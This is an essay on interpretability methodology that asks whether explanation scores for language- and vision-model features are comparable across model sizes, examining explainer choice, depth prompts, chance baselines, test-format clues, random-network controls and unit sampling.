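*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to explain dictionary features and tested them on Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, and Gemma-2-27B, which has 46. For the main measure, generative accuracy, another language model reads the explanation and writes ten sentences that should activate the feature. The score is the percentage that push the feature above half its recorded maximum. The input score is the percentage of features that respond more to sentences written to activate them than to neutral ones. For the output score, a judge has to identify which of three texts the model wrote with the feature amplified. The other two were written with other features amplified,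 and guessing gives about 33%.

| Model and layer | Relative depth | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.48 | 46.1% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.74 | 54.5% | 84.3% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 0.22 | 53.6% | 82.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 0.48 | 26.6% | 51.0% | 38.3% |

The paper's main results list two layers for each model under the headings "Layer 1" and "Layer 2". Comparing the models column by column pairs layer 20 of the smaller model with layer 10 of the larger one, and layer 31 with layer 22. Generative accuracy is 7.5 percentage points higher in the larger model for the first pair, but 28 points lower for the second. Layers 20 and 22 are the sensible pair because they have the same relative depth and nearly the same absolute position. For that pair, accuracy is 19.5 points lower in the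 larger model.

However, the middle of the network may be unrepresentative for comparing these models. He and colleagues also tested the 9B model at five depths. All three scores peaked at a relative depth of about 0.3 and dipped at about 0.5. The input score then recovered, while the output score kept falling towards the end of the network. In the 27B model, they tested a third layer, layer 34, at a relative depth of 0.74. Scores across its three layers followed a similar pattern but varied much more. They dipped sharply at layer 22, so a comparison at that layer's relative depth of 0.48 uses the larger model's lowest measured scores.

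The models also had different dictionaries, with about 16,000 features for the 9B model and 131,000 for the 27B. Each model's explainer was an adapted version of that model. When GPT-5 writes the explanations for both models, the gap between layers 20 and 22 is similar (38.9% against 18.6%). With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it shrinks to about 5 points (21.0% against 16.2%), so the size of the gap depends heavily on the explainer.

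Nearby layers can also differ a lot. Generative accuracy in the 9B model averaged 54.5% at layer 31 and, in a separate test, 41% at layer 29, though the explainer for layer 29 was initially trained on half as many features. Comparing one layer from each model isn't enough to measure an effect of size.

### Telling the explainer where a feature is

Information about depth can also get into the explanations. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 48-layer mixture-of-experts model (each layer contains many sub-networks, only a few of which process a given token). They gave their explainer, GPT-5.5, ten passages that activate a feature and a list of the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. The prompt also included the layer number, the total number of layers and the relative depth.

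The prompt then describes what to expect at each depth: shallow features should concern words, formatting and local grammar, middle ones should be more abstract, and deep ones should affect the output. Features that promote an output get names such as "Say comma". The explainer should use depth only as a tiebreaker.

This is a reasonable way to get useful labels, and Zhuo and colleagues mainly use them to work out what each expert in layer 30 does. It would be a problem in a study of how interpretability changes with depth, because ambiguous features would tend to get surface descriptions in early layers and output descriptions in late ones. A count of feature types by layer would then partly reflect the prompt.

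Telling the explainer how deep a feature's layer is could also distort a comparison between model sizes. Suppose the same ambiguous feature appears at layer 6 of a 12-layer model and layer 6 of a 48-layer one. The prompt would bias the explainer toward an abstract explanation for the small model and a surface-level one for the large model, so the two explanations might differ. If one is more accurate, the models get different scores for the same feature. Using such a prompt amounts to assuming that layers should be matched by relative depth.

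The naming rule could lower the scores of deep features especially. For example, a feature might fire on "Harlow" in "Harlow v. Dent" and make "v." the likely next token. "Say v." describes its effect well, but a scorer asked where the feature fires might mark "v." instead of "Harlow". The same feature would score well under the description "first party in the name of a court case".

A simple check would be to run the explainer on the same features three times, giving it the correct layer depth, a false depth, and no depth. If the scores change, the explainer should not be told the depth in a study that compares layers or model sizes.

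## Does the explainer limit what a score can show?

The score gap between the two Gemma 2 models at matching layers depended heavily on which language model wrote the explanations, even though the features were the same. A score therefore depends on both the unit and the explainer. If scores fall with size under a fixed explainer, it might be because no short description fits the larger model's units, or because those units track distinctions too fine for that explainer to detect or describe.

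For example, lawyers "distinguish" an earlier case when they argue that its facts are too different for it to apply. Suppose a small model has a unit that fires on the names of court cases, while a large model has one that fires only on the names of cases cited to distinguish them. These make up a fifth of the case names in the test. An explainer unfamiliar with the practice describes both units as "names of court cases", so four in five of its predicted firings for the large model's unit are wrong. But a lawyer could describe that unit exactly in a few words, so it is no messier than the small model's.

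This problem may grow with model size. Paulo and colleagues point out that to explain a feature by its inputs, the explainer has to approximate the computation behind the feature, which may be hard if the subject model is very capable. They found one feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its effect is easy to describe, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6.

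### Explainer, scorer or format?

The lawyer's unit could score badly even with the right explanation. A weak scorer might not recognise when a new passage distinguishes a case. And if the passages are only 32 tokens long, many will end before the court gives its reasons, so even a perfect explainer and scorer would lack the information they need. A low score alone doesn't show whether the remedy is a better explainer, a better scorer or longer passages.

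Using more than one test can help distinguish an imprecise explanation from an unclear feature. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on the idiom "under someone's belt", which the explainer described as "belt". The paper measures clarity by having a language model write texts from the description and checking whether they activate the feature more than ordinary text does. It measures responsiveness by having the model rate existing texts for the described concept and checking whether those that contain it activate the feature more. The belt feature has low clarity, because most sentences about belts don't activate it, but high responsiveness. This combination suggests an imprecise explanation of a fairly clean feature. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of such features in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B.

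Researchers can also test the explainer on artificial units whose correct explanations they know. Atkinson and Feucht describe a study that built text modules to respond to known properties, such as sarcasm. The explanation method correctly identified 88% of the properties, and about 67% when the researchers restricted the text available to it or added a lot of noise. I think a study of model size could test its explainer on artificial units that respond to increasingly fine distinctions, to find where it starts to fail.

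### What happens with stronger explainers and scorers?

According to Atkinson and Feucht, scores in OpenAI's 2023 experiments rose slowly as the explainer grew, and larger simulators were better but didn't reach human performance. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. The steep fall in scores as the subject model grew was therefore measured using an explainer and a simulator that both had known room for improvement.

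Paulo and colleagues later compared explainers and scorers on dictionary features from Gemma 2 9B. The table gives median scores. "Claude" is Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison of scorers used the same explanations for each scorer.

| Role and model | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer: Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Explainer: Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Explainer: Claude | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
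| Explainer: people | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Scorer: Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Scorer: Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Scorer: Claude | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Replacing Llama 70B with Llama 8B lowered the median score by the same amount whether the model was the explainer or the scorer, so the size of a drop doesn't show which one caused it.

Scores levelled off between the two strongest explainers, but better explanations may still have been possible. Paulo and colleagues had not tuned their prompts for Claude, and acknowledge that its explanations might have been better if they had. Explanations written by people also scored higher on simulation, though only 100 features had them. A plateau can also come from the test, since extra precision can't raise fuzzing or detection scores when the scorer can do the task without it.

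Puri and colleagues found less of a plateau on their clarity test. Clarity was 0.50 with Llama-3.1-8B as the explainer, 0.54 with Llama-3.3-70B, 0.58 with GPT-4o mini and 0.61 with GPT-4o. Responsiveness rose less, from 0.75 to 0.80 over the same range. Clarity was only 0.39 with the weakest of their six explainers, Llama-3.2-1B, but that model often failed to follow the required answer format, a problem unrelated to the features.

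They also compared how several models rated texts for a described concept, using GPT-4o's ratings as the standard. When GPT-4o judged that a text clearly contained the concept, Llama-3.1-8B agreed 86% of the time. When GPT-4o judged that a text partly contained it, Llama agreed only 15% of the time. A weak scorer may therefore distort scores most when many test passages are borderline, as they might be for a large model's finer features. These figures measure only agreement with GPT-4o, whose own ratings could be wrong.

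One way to check for such effects is to have two models swap roles as explainer and scorer, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* did with Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B. For the most important GPT-2 features in the uncorrected dictionary, the average AUC was 0.470 when Qwen explained and Mistral scored, and 0.665 when they swapped. For random features, it was 0.753 before the swap and 0.714 after. The swap changes the explainer and the scorer together, so it can't show which one matters. Separating them would take two more runs, in which each model scores its own explanations. Ideally there would also be a run with no explanation, as in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which includes a scorer trained with the explanation left blank.

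### Crossing explainers with model sizes

To test whether the explainer causes scores to fall as models get larger, a researcher can score both models with a weak explainer and then with a strong one, keeping the scorer, test passages and format the same. Here is an invented result.

| | Small subject | Large subject | Fall with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak explainer | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Strong explainer | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

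The strong explainer raised the small model's score by 0.05 and the large model's by 0.20. Noise aside, any score is a lower bound on what the best explanation could achieve under the same test, so the large model's units can reach at least 0.70. Three quarters of the original drop from the small model to the large one came from explanations that the weak explainer failed to find. The first row alone therefore doesn't show that the large model's units lack a good description.

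The remaining gap of 0.05 might disappear with an even stronger explainer, or it might be a real difference in how well any short explanation can fit the units. The scorer could also be making the gap look smaller than it is. If the scorer's mistakes prevent any explanation from scoring above 0.75, the small model has reached that ceiling, and a better scorer might give 0.90 for the small model and 0.75 for the large one, a gap of 0.15.

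Size may still make a practical difference despite this result. If a large model's units need a stronger explainer, they are harder to explain in at least one sense, and someone who has only the weak explainer still finds a gap of 0.20.

If the fall had been 0.20 with both explainers, stranger units would be a more plausible cause. Even then, both explainers might have missed the same distinctions or lacked the same context.

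The closest thing to a real version of this table comes from He and colleagues, who tested several explainers on both sizes of Gemma 2, always using GPT-5.4 mini as the evaluator. These are the results for layer 20 of the 9B model and layer 22 of the 27B model, which are at the same relative depth.

| Explainer | Generative accuracy, 9B | Generative accuracy, 27B | Gap | Gap in input score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
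| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 16.2% | 4.9 | 24.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 18.8% | 21.2 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 18.6% | 20.3 | 30.3 |
| Trained on the subject's features | 46.1% | 26.6% | 19.5 | 26.3 |

The gap doesn't shrink with stronger explainers. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5 nearly doubled generative accuracy for the smaller model but raised it by only about two points for the larger one. GPT-4o-mini hid most of the gap in generative accuracy because it did badly on both models. The input score shows a large gap with every explainer, and even GPT-4o-mini did fairly well on it for the 9B model.

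The trained explainer reached 26.6% on the larger model's features, so GPT-5 had not found the best available explanations, and its scores don't establish that those features are stranger. The comparison also covers only one matched pair of layers. At layer 10 of the 27B model, GPT-5 scored slightly lower than GPT-4o-mini (35.3% against 37.6%), while Claude scored 44.4%, so a generally stronger model isn't always a stronger explainer.

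The difference in dictionary width is a bigger problem. The 27B model's dictionary has about eight times as many features, and Puri and colleagues found that a wider dictionary can lower scores even when the subject model stays the same. When they widened Gemma-2-2B's dictionary from 16,000 to 65,000 features, clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 with their own explanations, and from 0.43 to 0.29 with those on Neuronpedia, a public database of features. They suggest that the wider dictionary's finer features are harder for the explainer to describe. If so, the gap between the two Gemma models could come largely from the dictionaries.

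Paulo and colleagues found the opposite for Gemma 2 9B, where a dictionary of 131,000 features had higher median scores than one of 16,000 (0.76 against 0.73 on fuzzing, and 0.74 against 0.70 on detection). The results may disagree because the tests differ. Someone who describes a unit that activates on distinguished cases as "names of court cases" can still pick out its passages from unrelated text, but most sentences written from that description won't activate it. Finer features might therefore look easier to interpret than coarser ones on a recognition test but harder on a writing test.

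van der Ben and colleagues also crossed two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, with two subject models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and kept the scorer fixed. They used the data to measure how consistently the explainers scored the same features, which is one part of measurement noise, and not to see whether the gap between models changed. Since the two subjects come from different families, such a change would have been hard to attribute to size anyway. There doesn't yet seem to be a study that crosses several explainers with several sizes of one family while controlling dictionary width and depth.

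### Short explanations and short passages

A stronger explainer can't give the right explanation if the required format has no room for it. OpenAI asked for short explanations and acknowledged that some neurons may behave in ways that can't be described briefly, or represent concepts for which people have no words. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the limitations OpenAI reported include neurons that respond to "five or six different things with no discernible pattern".

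Suppose a unit fires equally often on three unrelated things. An explanation that names only one of them covers a third of the firings, so its F1 is at most 0.5, even with no false alarms. An explanation that names all three could reach 1. The unit is polysemantic either way, but how much that lowers its score depends on the explanation format. Paulo and colleagues prompted the explainer to be concise and not to list possible interpretations, which might discourage it from naming all three.

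Paulo and colleagues found that the number and length of the example passages made little difference on average. Raising the number of examples from 10 to 40 increased the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and 60 examples brought no further gain. Changing the length had no significant effect. But they expect their method to miss features that depend on longer contexts. Such features may be too rare in one model to affect the average, but more common in a larger model that makes better use of distant text.

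A long enough explanation could score well by listing the phrases that activate a unit, without giving a general idea of what the unit does. A researcher could score explanations at several fixed lengths, such as 10, 50 and 200 words. If the larger model's units score lower than the smaller model's at the shorter lengths but the gap closes at 200 words, the larger model's units are more complicated but can still be described.

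English may also be too vague to describe what a unit responds to. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons in which GPT-4 was most confident, and questioned whether natural language is a good medium for explanations. Atkinson and Feucht quote its suggestion to use a programming language instead. A short program could specify "a capitalised name, then 'v.', then another capitalised name" exactly, but it would be hard to write one that detects whether a court is distinguishing the case.

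### Tools tuned to one model

Explanation methods can also favour the model on which researchers developed them. The 2023 vision study, for example, used synthetic images, which an algorithm makes by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to activate a unit more strongly. Earlier researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings mainly for GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that those settings didn't carry over to other models. The best settings sometimes differed even between units in the same layer.

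They therefore tuned two settings separately for each unit. The first was the number of adjustment steps, and they stopped once further steps brought little progress. The second was how strongly the algorithm pushes the images in a set to differ. They set this to the largest value they found at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any natural image did. They left vision transformers out of this part of the study because they found no method they could justify for those models.

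Tuning each unit by the same rule is fairer than using GoogLeNet's settings everywhere, but the researchers couldn't revisit every choice in the algorithm. Some of GoogLeNet's good results with synthetic images might still come from its long use as the test case. This possible advantage doesn't affect the results with photographs.

Similar problems can arise with language models. Puri and colleagues developed their prompts on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. That layer later had the highest clarity of the four they tested, and they note that this tuning may have biased the comparison. They also examined an explainer that the research group Transluce had trained on explanations chosen for high simulation scores. Its explanations had slightly higher clarity than their own but much lower responsiveness. An explainer tuned to one score can therefore do well on that score without being better overall.

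Some newer explainers read a feature's vector directly instead of passages that activate it, and for these, similarity to the subject model can matter more than size. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to explain Llama-3.1-8B. A judge rated from 0 to 100 how closely each explanation matched a reference description. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64. The larger model uses longer vectors, so it needed an added layer to convert the smaller model's vectors. Training this layer beforehand to align the two models' activations raised the score to 74.

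The choice of explainer can confound comparisons between subjects of different sizes. An 8B explainer used for both an 8B and a 70B subject from the same family will probably fit the smaller one better. If each subject explains itself, the explainer becomes stronger as the subject grows. Li and colleagues leave the effects of explainer capacity and subject complexity to future work. Explainers that only read passages avoid the problem of matching vectors, but they can still be better at some kinds of text than others.

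### Does only human understanding count?

One reasonable objection is that interpretability means interpretability to people. If GPT-5 can predict a unit's activity but nobody can follow its explanation, people have gained no understanding, however far a stronger explainer closes the gap. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI considered whether explanations might score well by conveying information in a way that people can't read, and checked that people preferred the higher-scoring ones.

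But people also differ in what they can recognise. A lawyer could explain the unit for distinguished cases and predict when it activates, while most other people would first need the term explained. The same unit would then get a high human score in one study and a low one in another. Using human judges makes the score depend on particular people instead of a particular language model.

In a pilot by Zimmermann and colleagues, the study's first authors and other members of their lab judged units from two models. The main experiment used crowd workers, who had at least five practice trials and received no instructions about what to look for. Crowd workers are well suited to testing whether a unit is clear to people without special training, but less suited to testing whether anyone could understand it, especially if larger models have more units for specialised subjects such as dog breeds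 or rare diseases.

Zimmermann and colleagues used the two most common interpretability methods, but acknowledge that their models might be interpretable by an undiscovered one. Human scores are therefore also lower bounds on interpretability. A study could measure human understanding and reduce the explainer's limits by having the strongest available model write the explanations and people predict the activations from them, with separate results for experts and non-experts.

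## Does the same score mean the same thing in every model?

People who score 0.8 on the units of two different models understand both equally well only if the chance level is the same for both. The chance level is the score someone would get without understanding the units at all. Zimmermann and colleagues took it to be 0.5 for all nine of their image models because participants choose between two images. But people can sometimes pick the right image without understanding the unit, and this may be easier in some models than in others.

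Suppose nobody understands any unit in either of two models, but clues in the test images reveal the answer on a fifth of the large model's trials and none of the small model's. People guess on the rest, so the small model scores 0.5 and the large one 0.6. A researcher who assumes a chance level of 0.5 for both would report that size improves interpretability.

### Answering by elimination

Colin and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in the two-choice task. In one of their examples, the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit isn't a corn detector, although it's hard to say what it does detect. A participant can still choose between two new pictures by rejecting the one that resembles the weak set.

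A control experiment on two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, measured how much this helps. It kept the weak examples and the two new images, but replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000. Such images give little or no information about what activates the unit, so people who relied on the strong examples should have scored 50%. On ResNet-50, 62 people scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials (95% interval 58.1 to 62.0). On ViT-B/32, 46 people scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials (51.3 to 55.9). Both scores are above 50%, and they differ by 6.4 percentage points.

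The difference may arise because elimination only works if the weak examples have something in common. A unit with large negative activations might respond most negatively to one kind of picture, such as corn. A unit that outputs zero for half of all images has no clear weakest images, so its weak examples could be an arbitrary mix that is no help in ruling anything out.

The control may not measure exactly how often people used elimination in the original study, since someone with nine clear strong examples has less reason to look at the weak ones. It also covers only two models of different designs, so it can't show whether the chance level rises or falls with model size.

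In an earlier experiment on a related task, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found a baseline well above 50%. Participants saw two copies of an image that strongly activated a unit in Inception v1, each with a plain square covering a different part, and chose the copy that still activated the unit more. They scored between 66% and 68% with example images, depending on the kind of example, and 60% without any. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have scored 63%. The examples therefore raised scores by 6 to 8 points, although a comparison with 50% would suggest 16 to 18.

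### Subtracting the baseline or dividing by the room above it

The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting each model's own baseline leaves 23 points above chance for ResNet-50 and 26.4 for ViT-B/32, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses.

However, ResNet-50 also had less room to improve, since a model with a baseline of 60% can gain at most 40 points, while one with a baseline of 53.6% can gain 46.4. The calculation below is not in their paper. Dividing each gain by the room available gives

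ResNet-50: (83 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.575

ViT-B/32: (80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6) = 0.569,

which is nearly a tie. The reversal therefore depends on the choice of correction.

The right correction depends on how elimination and understanding overlap. People would score a baseline of 60% if they answered 20% of trials correctly by elimination and guessed on the rest, and 53.6% if they answered 7.2% that way. The next table uses these figures to estimate the share of trials on which people understood the unit, under three assumptions.

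| Trials that elimination settles | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Never ones that people understand | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Unrelated to whether people understand them | 0.575 | 0.569 |
| Always ones that people understand | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The first row gives the same order as subtraction, the second is the calculation above, and the third restores the published order. Some overlap seems likely, because two images that look very different should make a trial easier by either route, but the control doesn't measure it.

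Sampling error is another reason not to rank these two models. In the pilot by Zimmermann and colleagues, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 84 units per model, the difference between two models is therefore uncertain by about 4.5 points either way, more than the published gap of 3 points. The difference in baselines is better established, at roughly 3 to 9 points assuming independent trials. A bias that large could create or hide a modest effect of model size.

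### Tasks with no wrong image to reject

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task, which participants could answer by elimination, with the clicking and describing tasks they used to compare ViT-S with ViT-B. In the clicking task, a heatmap shows how much each part of the new image matters to the feature. Some features depend on one small spot and others on half the picture, so the same click can be more impressive for one feature than for another.

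Their score tries to put all features on one scale. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels with values no higher than the clicked pixel's, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. Then

s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is below m,

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise.

A pixel of average strength scores 0.5 and the strongest pixel scores 1. Suppose someone clicks on a pixel stronger than 90% of the pixels in an image. If the feature is concentrated in a small area, so that the mean is higher than 80% of pixels, the click scores 0.75. If the feature is spread out and the mean is higher than only 50% of pixels, the same click scores 0.9.

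This anchors the score to the heatmap's mean, which differs slightly from anchoring it to what an uninformed person would get. Someone who clicks on pixels at random would score 0.75 − m/2 on average, which is 0.5 for the spread-out feature and 0.35 for the concentrated one. Real people don't click at random, though, and might click on the main object, which would often be right for features chosen because they matter to the classification. Giving some participants the explanation of a different feature would show how much they can score this way in each model.

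In the describing task, mismatched descriptions scored 0.19, which is the chance level, and correct ones scored 0.25 to 0.27 across the six models. Colin and colleagues make no separate correction for each model, because the same program scores all the descriptions. But the chance level could still differ between models. If most of one model's features concerned dogs, the description "a dog's ear" would fit many of the wrong features fairly well.

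People's confidence that they understand a feature is a poor substitute for these checks. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, but were worst at locating those features.

### Scoring well without the explanation

Automated scores have a chance level too, and the test's design can raise it. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random dictionary features of GPT-2 Small. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit an explanation. Neuronpedia had cut each passage where the feature was active to 17 tokens around its strongest activation, so the strongest activation was usually on the ninth token, and that token was usually marked. In passages where the feature was inactive, the marks were elsewhere.

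A rule that answers yes whenever the centre token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, without using the explanation or even the words. The language models that scored the same passages reached 0.838. Another rule can use only the number of marks, because silent passages had more of them (3.6 on average, against 1.9 in the others).

| Stored results | Centre rule | Count rule | Language-model scorers |
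|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 500 features | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 features | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |

The Gemma passages were longer and their peaks could fall anywhere, so the centre rule hardly works on them. A comparison of the two models' scores on Neuronpedia would therefore reflect differences in the tests' clues as well as in model size.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the code that probably produced them. If the marks in silent passages were placed at random, the centre rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. The count rule doesn't depend on where those marks are.

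There is a simple limit on what a rule can score from the marks alone. Suppose the rule answers yes for some set of mark patterns. If a share P₊ of active passages and a share P₋ of silent ones have those patterns, its balanced accuracy is

½ [P₊ + (1 − P₋)] = ½ (1 + P₊ − P₋).

The best possible rule picks the patterns that maximize P₊ − P₋. This maximum is the total variation distance, TV, and no rule based on marks can score above ½(1 + TV). If the best set of patterns occurs in 95% of active passages and 5% of silent ones, TV is 0.9 and the limit is 0.95. If every pattern is equally common in both, TV is zero and any such rule scores exactly 0.5 on average. Chen proposes making the patterns equally common by giving each silent passage the marks of a randomly chosen active passage for the same feature, but didn't test this.

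In simulation tests, a simulator can also get a respectable correlation by recognising which passages are active, even if it can't tell which words in them activate the neuron. OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five and nowhere else had an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this rule. Reporting the correlation within passages separately would distinguish these two abilities.

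### Do the clues change the results?

Scorers may not use a clue just because the test contains it. Chen looked for cases where the centre rule gave the wrong answer and found only 16 for each language model. The models rarely followed the rule in those cases, but there were too few to establish whether they use it.

Chen also tested whether the clue changes which features look most interpretable. A commercial model called Jev simulated 49 GPT-2 features twice, once on Neuronpedia's centred passages and once on ordinary web text cut at random positions. Chen decided before the analysis to count the clue as harmful if scores on the centred passages correlated more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with scores on ordinary text. The rank correlation was 0.51 with the centre rule and 0.73 with ordinary text, so the test did not show that the clue reorders features, though the uncertainty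 is large enough that some reordering remains possible.

Jev's average score did fall, from 0.478 on the centred passages to 0.331 on ordinary text, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The two sets of passages also differed in length and in the share that were active, so the clue may not explain the whole fall. A change in level matters more for comparing models than for ranking features within one model, because a comparison of two sizes relies on their average scores. Chen didn't test whether such clues distort comparisons between dictionaries.

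Swapping explanations between features tests more directly whether the scorer uses them. On ordinary text, the wrong explanations lowered Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013 and that of an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.194 to 0.019, so both were using the explanations.

A scorer trained on the same kind of data as the test should also be compared with one trained without explanations. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's centred passages to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same kind of network trained without explanations scored 0.438, so most of the first score could come from the passages rather than the explanations.

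### Networks with random weights

A scorer can use the explanation properly and still give high scores to a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues showed this with random versions of Pythia at five sizes (70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters). They used three kinds of random network. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, but in one of these they kept the trained vectors that represent each token.

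Random networks can have easily explained features because they still treat the same token consistently. If "papers" always enters the network as the same vector, the vectors in later layers will usually have something in common wherever "papers" appears, and a dictionary can find a feature for it. In one random version of Pythia-6.9B, a feature fired on "papers", and another version had features for "small" and "tasks". An explainer should be able to describe all of these easily. When each occurrence of a token got a new random vector instead, scores fell to near chance.

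That result also makes it less likely that clues in the marks produced the high scores. Heap and colleagues based their scoring on delphi, an open-source program. Its current version always marks the same position in silent passages, and Chen found that a rule using this position scores 0.978. If Heap and colleagues' scorer had used such a clue, it should have done well on the fresh random vectors too.

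A high score in this test means that the explanation predicts when the feature fires. A feature can score well even if the network didn't learn it during training and doesn't use it for anything. Similar scores also don't show that trained and random networks have the same kinds of features. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, features that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to have worse explanations. The trained version also had features that fired on many different tokens and still scored well, but this difference isn't visible in the average score.

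It is unclear why the random networks' scores rose with size. Another test by Heap and colleagues counts against their suggestion that wider dictionaries were responsible. The largest model's dictionary was eight times as wide as the smallest model's, but when they widened Pythia-160M's dictionary by the same factor, from 16 to 128 features per dimension, scores stayed about the same.

### Random dictionaries

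The dictionary can also score well without learning much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and restricted the dictionary instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These features averaged 0.88 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary dictionary.

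This restriction still leaves a lot of room for learning, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. A stricter version fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as evidence that dictionaries don't work.

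Random dictionaries and random networks serve as different checks when comparing model sizes. If a random dictionary scores as well as a trained one on the same model, the score is little evidence that the trained dictionary found the model's own features. We can learn little from the score about what training added to a network if a random network scores just as well.

### Why one baseline isn't enough

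Researchers sometimes measure a baseline on one model and assume it applies to others. This assumption can fail. In the Pythia results, the gap between trained and random networks narrowed as model size increased. The invented example below follows the same pattern.

| | Small model | Large model | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| Random network | 0.60 | 0.83 | +0.23 |
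| Trained minus the small random network | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| Trained minus the random network of the same size | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.08 |

A researcher who measured only the small model's baseline would conclude that training adds more interpretable structure in the large model, but measuring both baselines leads to the opposite conclusion. The problem from the two-choice task also applies here, since the large model has only 0.17 of room above its baseline and the small one has 0.40. Dividing each model's gain over its baseline by that room gives 0.25 for the small model and 0.12 for the large one, so in this case the small model shows the larger gain under both corrections.

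The baseline can change with the method as well as the model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) tested two ways of translating directions in a model's weights into lists of tokens, and scored each list by how similar its tokens were to one another. For one set of directions in a Pythia model with 125 million parameters, the logit lens scored 0.116 and its trained version, the tuned lens, scored 0.167. On random matrices, they scored 0.070 and 0.116. Both lenses therefore beat their random baselines by nearly the same amount, about 0.05, although the tuned lens's raw score was much higher. Both methods did poorly in preliminary tests on larger models, so even a carefully measured result at one size may not carry over to another.

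Measuring a baseline at every size makes the comparison fairer but noisier. Suppose each average has a standard error of 0.015, as it would with 100 features whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is then about 0.021 for the difference between a trained network and its baseline, and 0.03 for the change in that difference between two sizes. With 100 features per network, a change smaller than about 0.06 would be hard to detect.

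## Which units should be tested, and how many?

Scoring more features would narrow that margin, but even a large sample can be drawn from the wrong units. Every rule for choosing units selects a particular population, which can change with model size even when the rule stays the same.

| Rule for choosing units | What the average describes | How the population can shift with size |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit equally likely | The typical unit | Towards whichever layers widen most |
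| Layer first, then a unit in it | The typical layer | Added layers change the mix |
| Most important to the output | The units that drive predictions | A fixed number is a smaller share of a larger model |
| Most important on shared inputs | The units used on those inputs | The chosen units may explain less of each decision |
| Active in a sample of inputs | Units that fire often or strongly enough | More units may fail the filter |

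### Units, layers and importance

Suppose an image network has 100 units in an early layer, with an average interpretability score of 0.9, and 100 in a late layer, with an average of 0.7. The average across all units is 0.8. A larger version has the same number of early units but 900 late ones, and each layer's average is unchanged. The average across all units falls to 0.72, although neither layer is harder to understand.

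In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues chose a layer uniformly at random and then a unit within it, because convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers. Both networks in the example score 0.8 under this rule. However, the score no longer describes the average unit, since each early unit in the larger network is nine times as likely to be chosen as each late one. In Pythia, this rule is equivalent to drawing uniformly from all units, because every layer of a given model has the same number of neurons.

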